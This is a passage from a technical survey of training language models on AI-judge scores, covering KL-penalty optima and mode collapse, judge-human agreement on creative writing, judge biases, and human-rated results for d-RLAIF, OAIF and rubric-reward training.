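where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Reinforcement learning thus also fits a target distribution, but one that combines the reference model with the judge's scores.

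Suppose the reference model tells the sad, funny and strange stories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge gives them rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The optimum depends heavily on β:

| Policy | Sad | Funny | Strange | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 3.0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 2.5 |
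| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 1.0 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |

A mild preference for the strange story makes the policy more varied than the reference model, because the reference model wrote that story least often. Weakening the penalty then concentrates the policy on that story. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scored answer, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others.

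At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. In the d-RLAIF runs of Lee and colleagues, the reward had a weight of 0.95 and the penalty a weight of 0.05, so β was effectively 0.053. If they rescaled the judge's ten-point scale linearly, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary over the other by 68, and a lead of a tenth of a point, which no reader would notice, multiplies them by 1.5.

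*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that the objective, at common settings, specifies mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few answers, so it would happen even with a perfect training algorithm. The paper also examines equal rewards. If the judge gives all three stories 0.5, the optimum keeps the reference model's probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at every value of β. The objective doesn't favor variety for its own sake, and a good but rare story becomes more common only if it scores higher than the others.

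Their remedy, MARA, gives a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. In the equal-reward case at β = 0.1, adding 0.051 to the funny story's reward and 0.092 to the strange one's would make all three stories equally likely. The developer has to decide which answers count as good, which is easy for a correct answer to a mathematics problem but much harder for a story that scores 7.4.

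A common explanation for the difference between the methods is that forward KL is "mode-covering" and reverse KL, the direction $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ in the reinforcement learning objective, is "mode-seeking". Lambert describes the reverse form as penalizing the policy only where it places probability, so the policy can produce one kind of good answer and leave out the rest. This matters when the policy can't match its target, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target's shape usually matters more. In the example, a policy that never produced the funny story would fall short of the optimum at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.02 the target is almost entirely the strange story. Using forward KL as the penalty does not reliably solve the problem, because the resulting target may also be narrow.

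Skobelev and colleagues split any gap in variety between such a policy and human writers into two parts. More data and better training can reduce the distance between the trained policy and the optimal policy, but not the distance between the optimal policy and human writing.

### Whether the KL penalty causes narrowing

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself. If 80% of raters prefer a sad story to a funny one, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their choices gives the sad story a reward log 4 (about 1.39) higher. If the reference model generates both stories equally often, the optimal policy's odds of generating the sad story are $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At β = 1, the policy would generate it 80% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the upper end of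 the range that Slocum and colleagues give as typical, it would do so 99.9999% of the time.

They trace this to the penalty's two functions, which a standard identity separates:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes text that the reference model would rarely produce. Because both have the same weight β, lowering it to let the policy move away from the reference model also lowers the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a separate weight α, which makes the optimum proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha} e^{r/\alpha}$. In the three-story example with β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the shares change from 18%, 29% and 53% to 25%, 32% and 43%.

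Soft Preference Learning has an advantage over raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make output more varied. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, whereas Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole stories and keeps their order of probability, so the best story stays the most likely. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. A model trained with DPO kept writing about a Dr. Amelia and an ailing parent or grandparent, and at a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code and foreign characters. But Soft Preference Learning also makes poor stories more likely, and Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when they raised α far enough.

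Other papers draw the opposite conclusion about the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every answer that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This guarantee is true but weak, because at β = 0.02 the sad story keeps a probability of only about 1 in 9,000. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to maximizing average reward and describe the penalty as merely opposing it.

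Sinha and colleagues are closer to the truth on this point. For a fixed reward, strengthening the KL penalty brings the policy back towards the reference model's variety, and removing it leaves only the top-scored answer. Slocum and colleagues' calculation is correct, but it shows that the penalty is too weak relative to the reward to preserve minority preferences, and that a single setting is a clumsy way to control two things.

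Sinha and colleagues add that training can favor the more common of two equally good answers. In their simplified model, which has one parameter per answer, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate $p_i a_i - p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an answer's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the average. Suppose the sad and funny stories both earn 1, the strange one earns 0, and their starting probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. Both good stories have an advantage of 0.2, but the log ratio of sad to funny grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. This drift slows as the strange story disappears, and if all three stories earned the same, every advantage would be zero and only sampling noise could change the probabilities. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable.

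They suggest dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group, which makes each answer's share proportional to its reward. Rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to shares of 27%, 33% and 40%. This is difficult to apply to judge-scored stories. The shares depend on where the scale starts, so adding 1 to every score would change them to 31%, 33% and 36%. Two sampled stories are also almost never identical, so a developer would need some way to decide which ones count as the same.

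The 80% example also needs adjusting for d-RLAIF. A Bradley-Terry reward reflects the share of raters who prefer an answer, but a direct judge's score isn't tied to that share, so d-RLAIF amplifies the judge's taste. A lead of 1.39 would require a gap of more than six points on Lee and colleagues' ten-point scale, and a judge might well give both stories a 7. Their odds would then stay as they were in the reference model, even though four in five readers preferred the sad one. A judge that gave sad stories an extra half point would multiply their odds by about 8 at the optimum, even if readers were evenly divided.

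Some amplification is useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error, which a policy should not reproduce. On open-ended tasks, however, readers often disagree because their tastes differ.

### When imitating a stronger teacher wins

The optimum formula covers every answer with nonzero probability, but a training run learns only from the answers it samples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model of this problem in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* to explain why imitating a strong teacher had matched or beaten AI feedback in their language-model experiments. The model is a bandit, a task in which a policy repeatedly chooses one action and receives its reward. It has 100 actions, ranked by true reward. The teacher's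 choices center on the 80th percentile and the untrained student's on about the 40th.

For SFT, the student learned from 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For AI feedback, Sharma and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, used the true reward to label the better action in each pair, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and computed the optimal policy at β = 0.1. Feedback improved the student, but SFT earned a higher average reward even though its actions were more spread out. Feedback did worse, even though the labels came from the true reward, because the student's samples contained almost none of the best actions and the reward model could not reliably learn how good those actions were.

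Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could outperform supervised fine-tuning only if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile and the policy concentrated on them. A policy concentrated on good actions has a higher average reward than one that spreads its choices more widely, because it makes fewer bad choices. The size of this benefit depends on the measure, because one terrible answer can greatly lower an average score but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

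This bandit represents canonical RLAIF or ordinary DPO. The fresh sampling in d-RLAIF can make a large difference. Suppose the quality of a student's stories follows a bell curve centered on the 40th percentile with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 3 stories in 100,000 would reach the 80th percentile. If training on the better samples moved the center to the 60th percentile, about 2 in 100 would reach the 80th, and about one in six groups of eight stories would contain one for the judge to reward.

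Fresh samples do not change the optimum, however, because the reference model stays fixed. If the reward rises by 0.01 per percentile, the optimum at β = 0.1 is a bell curve of the same width centered on the 50th percentile. To center it on the 80th, a developer would have to lower β to 0.025. Weakening the penalty this much would be risky in the bandit, because the policy could exploit errors in the learned reward. A direct judge evaluates the new stories, so the developer can lower the penalty further, as long as the judge can still identify the better ones.

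Reinforcement learning depends on finding small changes that each raise the judge's score. If slightly better stories are slight variations on the ones the policy already writes, repeated sampling can find them. If the better stories have a different structure, and half-successful attempts at that structure score worse than the plain version, training will move the policy away from it. Fine-tuning on a teacher's examples can teach the new structure directly. This is a strong theoretical argument for combining the methods, with imitation to introduce kinds of writing that the policy would not otherwise sample and a judge to select among them.

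### What theory leaves to experiment

The formulas take the judge's scores as given. Whether a policy near the optimum writes better stories depends on whether those scores match readers' opinions, especially on text unlike anything the judge has seen. The predicted loss of variety depends on how much the judge's scores differ between stories that readers consider equally good, and no theory gives the size of that difference.

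The formulas also don't show how close a run gets to its optimum. Developers usually stop after a limited number of updates. Many use GRPO, which rescales the rewards, and some leave out the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimum is a single top-scored answer per prompt, but a short run may end far from it. The starting point also matters, because if SFT has already narrowed the reference model, reinforcement learning starts from that narrower range of outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the stage at which models lose variety differs with their training data.

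The probabilities in these formulas also apply to exact strings of text. Two doctor stories with the same plot but different wording count as different answers, so a policy could have high entropy and still tell the same story in many different wordings. Measurement is needed to tell whether training reduces the number of plots or only the number of phrasings.

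## How well AI judges agree with people on subjective quality

Before training with a judge, researchers usually test how often its verdicts match people's existing ratings of the same texts. On summaries, strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. They agree with people less often on fiction, and least often on stories written by language models, which are the only stories a judge scores in d-RLAIF.

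### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy on preference pairs. A person and the judge each pick the better of two texts, and accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree, so guessing gives about 50%.

Plain agreement can mislead when raters give verdicts such as "original" or "not original", because one verdict may be much more common. Suppose a reader calls 20 of 100 doctor stories original. A judge that rejects every story agrees with this reader 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

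$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same rate of positive verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that rejects everything, both are 0.8, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second judge calls 20 stories original, and 8 of them are among the reader's 20. The two agree on those 8 and on the 68 that both reject, so $p_o$ is 0.76. $p_e$ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. The second judge agrees with the reader less often than the first does, but only the second judge's verdicts help predict the reader's. On preference pairs where either text is equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.25 corresponds to an accuracy of 62.5%.

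### Summaries and general chat

Early evidence for trusting AI labels came from summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues found that the large version of PaLM 2 matched human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, the small version on 73.8%, and the extra-small version, their d-RLAIF judge, on 62.7%. Human annotators agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs. The comparison somewhat favors the AI judges, because Lee and colleagues tested them only on pairs where the annotator was very confident, while the human figure is an estimate for the whole dataset.

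Asking the large judge to explain its reasoning before answering slightly raised its accuracy on summaries, from 76.1% to 77.5% with short instructions and from 77.4% to 78.0% with detailed ones. Worked examples often lowered accuracy. Eight examples cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%, although two examples helped when the judge had to pick the less harmful reply.

For general chat, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 result of over 80% agreement between strong judges and people. Shen and colleagues report lower agreement on a different set of 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4o matched 67.1% of these preferences without a rubric, 55.2% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 73.7% with refined rubrics. Their method therefore improves agreement with human preferences as well as performance on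 JudgeBench's questions of correctness. But chat users often prefer an answer because it is right or follows the instructions, so these comparisons only partly test agreement on taste.

### Stories and other creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its human preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. Each of its 2,480 test pairs contains two human-written stories. The winner has more votes, by a margin of at least a quarter of its own total, and was posted later than the loser, so it did not win by being visible for longer.

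Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 60% and 58%. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs, and the best reached 78% with only 8 billion parameters. Training such a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes depend on more than quality, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

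Judges did much worse on pairs written by models. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese from the outputs of 20 models, in genres from poetry to advertising. They screened out factual errors, bad grammar and large differences in length, and trained annotators rated the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen prompted judges agreed with the annotators on an average of 53.9% of pairs. In English, the best judge agreed on 68.7%, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on 48.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 80% of English poetry pairs but only 35% of scripts, though each of these genres seems to contain only about 25 pairs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

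One reward model that reasons before it answers reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues attribute its score to the reasoning, but two other reward models of the same type reached only 57% and 63%, and the prompted judges with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage.

Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 263 of the same pairs, each in both orders. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because a judge that changes its verdict with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders.

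| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy over both orders | Pairs where the order changed the verdict | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |

Low accuracy can therefore have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right fairly often when its verdict did not depend on the order, so discarding its inconsistent verdicts would leave usable ones on about 40% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent, but its preferences differed from the annotators'. Rubrics raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57%, while the other judges in the table stayed about the same or got slightly worse. All six judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

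Reward models trained on human judgments of writing clearly outperform prompted judges in several of these tests. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one on about 1,000 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. It scored 74% on a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons, while prompted judges, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored close to 50%. Reward models trained on general preferences do not have this advantage, and four of them averaged 52.7% in the test by Ying and colleagues. For fiction, then, d-RLAIF avoids paying for human labels but gives up the kind of judge that has agreed best with readers.

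### Known biases

**Position.** The table shows how strongly the order of two texts can affect a verdict. d-RLAIF avoids this bias because its judge scores one story at a time. The other biases affect separate scores too.

Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story won 65% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer story would have scored 65%. Several real judges scored lower than that on the balanced set. A reward model trained on the unbalanced pairs usually favored the longer story. Readers may have good reasons to like longer stories, but a policy can add length without adding the qualities that readers liked.

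**Surface style.** Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. One answer was about 12,000 tokens long but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 and human raters scored it 5.87.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how people and an AI judge rated 100 stories by people and 100 by models, from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The judge's ratings for creativity correlated mainly with its ratings for elaboration, and not at all with its ratings for surprise. People's ratings for creativity were most closely linked to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise.

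For stories written by people, the rank correlation between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. On this scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.23 means the judge and the readers put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order.

**Self-preference.** The same readers rated the two groups of stories about equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 for people's stories and 3.27 for models'. The judge gave people's stories 4.90 and every model's story a perfect 5. In a GRPO run, the policy would learn nothing from these identical 5s. Computing an expected score from the judge's probabilities would restore some differences, but nothing in these results suggests that those differences would match readers' opinions.

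Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a case in which a model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. Newer models show the same tendency in academic prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote sections of real papers and judged them against the published versions. They preferred the models' sections, both in direct comparisons and with model-written rubrics. The researchers then adjusted the rubrics until the human sections in a training set scored higher, and with these rubrics the human sections of new papers scored higher too. This shows that a rubric can separate the two kinds of writing, but the paper only assumes that the human sections were better.

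Self-preference may partly be a preference for familiar text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that later work linked it to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model family produced it. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, the judge gave higher marks, even for novelty, to stories whose words it could predict more easily. Readers also slightly favored these stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether the later stages of training create this preference by having models from each stage compare very short stories by another model family. Later training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. Switching to a less heavily trained version of a judge may therefore not reduce its preference for predictable prose.

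### When readers disagree

A judge's score can hide disagreement among readers, just as a Bradley-Terry reward can. Suppose half of all readers give a grim doctor story 9 out of 10 and a funny one 5, and the other half do the reverse. A judge that gives both stories 7 matches the average rating, even though no reader gave either story a 7. It would also give 7 to a passable story that everyone rates 7, so training on its scores would not favor a story that half of readers love over the passable one.

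Even experts agree only moderately on creative quality. Ten creative-writing experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories, some written by models and some from *The New Yorker*. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.41, ranging from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for originality of theme. GPT-4's average kappa with the experts was 0.035.

*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used five of these tests to build a judge that predicts a particular expert's verdict. One model scores the story twice, once with the expert's identifier and once with the expert's written explanation. The difference between the two scores measures how far the explanation shifts the prediction. A second model uses the story, the question and this difference to predict the expert's yes-or-no answer.

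With 7 billion parameters, this judge reached a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for a model fine-tuned to write the explanation and the verdict. Its predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 with one example. However, a plain classifier without the extra score correlated more strongly than the new method at the two smallest model sizes and less strongly at the two largest.

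This result also may not carry over fully to training. The extra score depends on the expert's explanation, which may give away the verdict, and the paper does not make clear what would replace the explanation for a new story. The identifier has only three values for ten experts, so it may not refer to the same person in every story. A judge fitted to one reader is still a reasonable goal, because it would not have to average out differences between readers.

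Averaging human ratings also makes AI judges look better than they are. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On how well an answer completed its task, the correlation was 0.42 between a judge and a single rater, and 0.47 between two raters. The judges' correlation with the average of the three raters was 0.52, apparently above the human level. The average is easier to match because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out.

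This may explain a result in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where a judge agreed with people on 89.9% of ratings and people agreed with one another on 91.6%. On diversity, the more subjective set of ratings, the judge's agreement rate was slightly higher than people's, but only the judge was compared with the combined human rating.

Judges also agree with one another more than they agree with people. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ratings of whether an answer's language was acceptable, and found a correlation of 0.36 between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. Averaging several judges' scores brought them closer to what the judges had in common but no closer to the human ratings. A developer who replaces one judge with a panel may therefore get steadier rewards with the same bias.

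### From ordinary outputs to optimized ones

All these tests use texts that nobody optimized for the judge. Suppose a judge's score is a story's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. This judge would pick the better of two random stories 75% of the time, more often than any prompted judge in LitBench. But if a developer samples many stories and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its score advantage over a typical story comes from better quality and half from error.

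Fein and colleagues tested this kind of selection by generating 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Their best reward model picked the top and bottom story for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a weak result for the model's first and last choices out of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been right on 73% of the human-written pairs, did no better than chance on the generated pairs. The reward model of Chakrabarty and colleagues did better. Nine experienced writers agreed with its ranking of paragraphs 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point.

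Training with an AI judge can amplify the judge's biases more than using it only to select outputs, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge consistently overrates. A test on ordinary pairs may not reveal these biases. For example, if the test contains few very ornate stories, a judge that overrates ornate prose can score as well as one whose errors are random.

There is little direct evidence on whether a judge's agreement with people predicts training results, and the findings are mixed. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the AI labels matched human preferences, and people preferred the policy trained on the labels that matched better. But Liu and colleagues later found that a judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of outputs did not predict how well the judge worked in training.

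## Training experiments rated by people

A policy trained on an AI judge's scores usually does well when the same judge grades it afterwards, even if it has only learned the judge's quirks. Human raters are a better test because the policy was not trained on their ratings. But people share some of the judges' biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Their time is also expensive, so many studies cover only 50 to 300 prompts.

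Raters also usually see one output per model for each prompt, which hides repetition across outputs. Lee and colleagues noticed that several summaries from one of their RLAIF policies ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the original posts. A rater may barely notice this ending in one summary but would recognize the pattern after reading fifty.

### The original d-RLAIF experiment

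Lee and colleagues started reinforcement learning from two versions of PaLM 2 XS, which also served as the SFT baselines. The summary model had been trained on Reddit users' own summaries, while the dialogue model had only general instruction tuning. The dialogue prompts came from an Anthropic dataset of more than 40,000 conversations, each with two possible replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

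Raters read a post or conversation and ranked outputs from several policies, without ties. The researchers counted how often each policy's output ranked above another's. Across all their experiments, three people independently ranked each of about 2,000 sets of outputs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.6 and 0.7.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy named first won. A dash marks a comparison with no reported figure.

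| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Dialogue | Dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Canonical RLAIF with the same small judge, against SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Canonical RLAIF with a large judge, against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| d-RLAIF against canonical RLAIF with the same judge | 60% | 56% | – | – |

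The dialogue judge was a copy of the starting policy, so the 66% win rate can't be due to feedback from a stronger model. PaLM 2 XS could apparently identify replies that were better than the ones it usually wrote.

Length explains part of the gain on summaries. Canonical RLAIF with the large judge produced summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for SFT. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The correction lowers d-RLAIF's win rate from 74% to 65%.

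This correction is rough, because a longer summary may win by including something important from the post, and the regression would still attribute that win to length. The corrected figures are also unstable. Lee and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT again in a separate experiment on combining human and AI feedback, and the corrected win rate was 67%, not 61%. Raters never compared d-RLAIF with RLHF directly, and the four-point difference between them in the table is smaller than this six-point gap, so it isn't evidence that d-RLAIF is better than training on human preferences.

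Lee and colleagues also used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit questions and replies. After controlling for length, they found that neither RLHF nor canonical RLAIF gave a meaningful improvement over SFT. They mention this only briefly, but it matters here because answering requests for advice is more open-ended than summarizing.

The SFT baselines were also easy to beat. The summarization baseline was trained on Reddit users' own summaries, and raters preferred canonical RLAIF's summaries to those in 79% of comparisons. More summaries of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, though better ones might have. The baseline also made only one pass through its data, while reinforcement learning made eight passes through the posts. For dialogue, the researchers could have fine-tuned a model on the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset. Without that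 comparison, the 66% result shows that d-RLAIF improved a general assistant, but not whether SFT on the same task would have improved it as much.

Lee and colleagues didn't try d-RLAIF on harmless dialogue or measure how varied any policy's outputs were. Canonical RLAIF had its clearest advantage on harmless dialogue, where raters classed 88% of its replies as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

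### Why a weak judge was good enough

The d-RLAIF judge matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, yet people clearly preferred the policy trained on its scores. The 62.7% figure may understate how useful those scores were, because position bias affects verdicts on pairs but not scores for single summaries.

Random errors also matter less in training than in a single verdict. Suppose the policy needs to learn to include a post's question in its summary, and the judge correctly favors summaries that do so in 62.7% of comparisons. Over 10,000 independent comparisons, correct verdicts would outnumber wrong ones by about 2,540, while chance would typically shift this margin by only about 100. The policy would learn to include the question, though more slowly than with a better judge.

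The canonical RLAIF runs of Lee and colleagues support this explanation. A reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched held-out human preferences 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on the large judge's labels. The resulting policies beat SFT in 68% and 71% of comparisons, respectively. The difference between these win rates was not statistically significant, and both fell to 59% after the length correction.

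Two runs differed only in how well the large judge's labels matched human preferences. The reward model trained on the poorer labels was more accurate, at 77.9% compared with 74.2%, but raters preferred the policy trained with the other reward model 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people rate the result.

A bias toward long summaries would not average out in this way, and the judge and the human raters may share it. A weak judge's usefulness also depends on how good the policy already is. It can detect that a summary leaves out the main point of a post, but it may not help choose between two competent summaries.

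### Fresh comparisons with a stronger judge

The human evaluation of OAIF, Guo and colleagues' method, gives some idea of what a better judge adds. OAIF uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The policy was again PaLM 2 XS, but the judge was PaLM 2 L. Three raters scored each output from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose OAIF's output 58% of the time, ordinary DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and canonical RLAIF's 3%, and declared a tie 26% of the time. The paper's introduction lists the SFT baseline among the four, but the chart of results shows ordinary DPO instead, so the 58% does not show that raters preferred OAIF to SFT.

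Comparing OAIF with ordinary DPO isolates the value of fresh feedback fairly well because both use the same loss. The comparison isn't exact, because ordinary DPO learned from human preferences while OAIF learned from an AI judge's.

| Task | OAIF preferred | Tie | Ordinary DPO preferred | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
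| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

The unrounded percentages for summaries correspond exactly to 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91, so the sample was probably small. Even so, 58 wins to 7 losses is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On helpful dialogue, OAIF's advantage over SFT shrank when its replies were shorter. OAIF scored 4.08 and its SFT baseline 3.19. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer short answers, OAIF's score fell to 3.72, and with very short answers it fell to 3.26, barely above SFT. Some of this loss is to be expected, since a very short reply has less room for useful advice. On summaries, which the researchers grouped by length, OAIF's outputs were better than the other methods' at the same length.

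OAIF gave a much smaller benefit with a small judge. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, its summaries scored 3.41, about the same as RLHF's 3.38 and well below the 3.95 it scored with the large judge. In this experiment, fresh feedback on each new output did not make up for the weakest judge. Gemini Pro, standing in for human raters, compared OAIF with canonical RLAIF, which used a reward model trained on the large judge's labels. It preferred OAIF in 41% of comparisons when OAIF used the small judge, 52% with a medium-sized judge and 82% with the large judge.

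### Research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested judge-scored training on a task that needs much more expertise. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had to write a plan of at most 750 words for a research goal. A language model had extracted the goals, and ten grading criteria for each, from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting policy graded every plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and efficient in cost and effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for exceeding the length limit or breaking the format.

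The researchers recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's. They judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria, compared with 73.8% for the starting model's.

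All three experts favored the trained model for 31 goals and the starting model for 2. This is close to the split expected from the 70% preference rate alone. If three raters each picked the trained model 70% of the time, independently of one another, they would all favor it for about 34 goals in 100 and all reject it for about 3. The experts therefore clearly preferred the trained model overall, but their ratings show little sign that they agreed on which particular plans were better.

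Experts preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the stated requirements (77.1%), likely results (73.4%) and soundness (72.5%). They preferred them in only 43.7% of comparisons for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the model that judged the plans during training. It scored them higher and higher for efficiency, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them lower and lower. From about step 120, the two models' overall scores also diverged as the plans filled up with superfluous details, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

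Automatic grades would often have differed from the experts' judgments of individual plans. Cohen's kappa between the majority verdict of three frontier models and the experts' consensus was 0.297, which would mean about 65% raw agreement if either plan were equally likely to win. The training judge was a weaker model, so this figure does not apply to it.

The study also includes a striking comparison with SFT, although people did not rate it. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, on reference plans that Llama 4 Maverick had written with the original papers at hand. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the plans against the criteria:

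| Source of the plans | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 12.0% |
| After SFT on the reference plans | 3.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, graded by the 4B model | 21.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, graded by the 30B model, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| The reference plans themselves | 24.1% |

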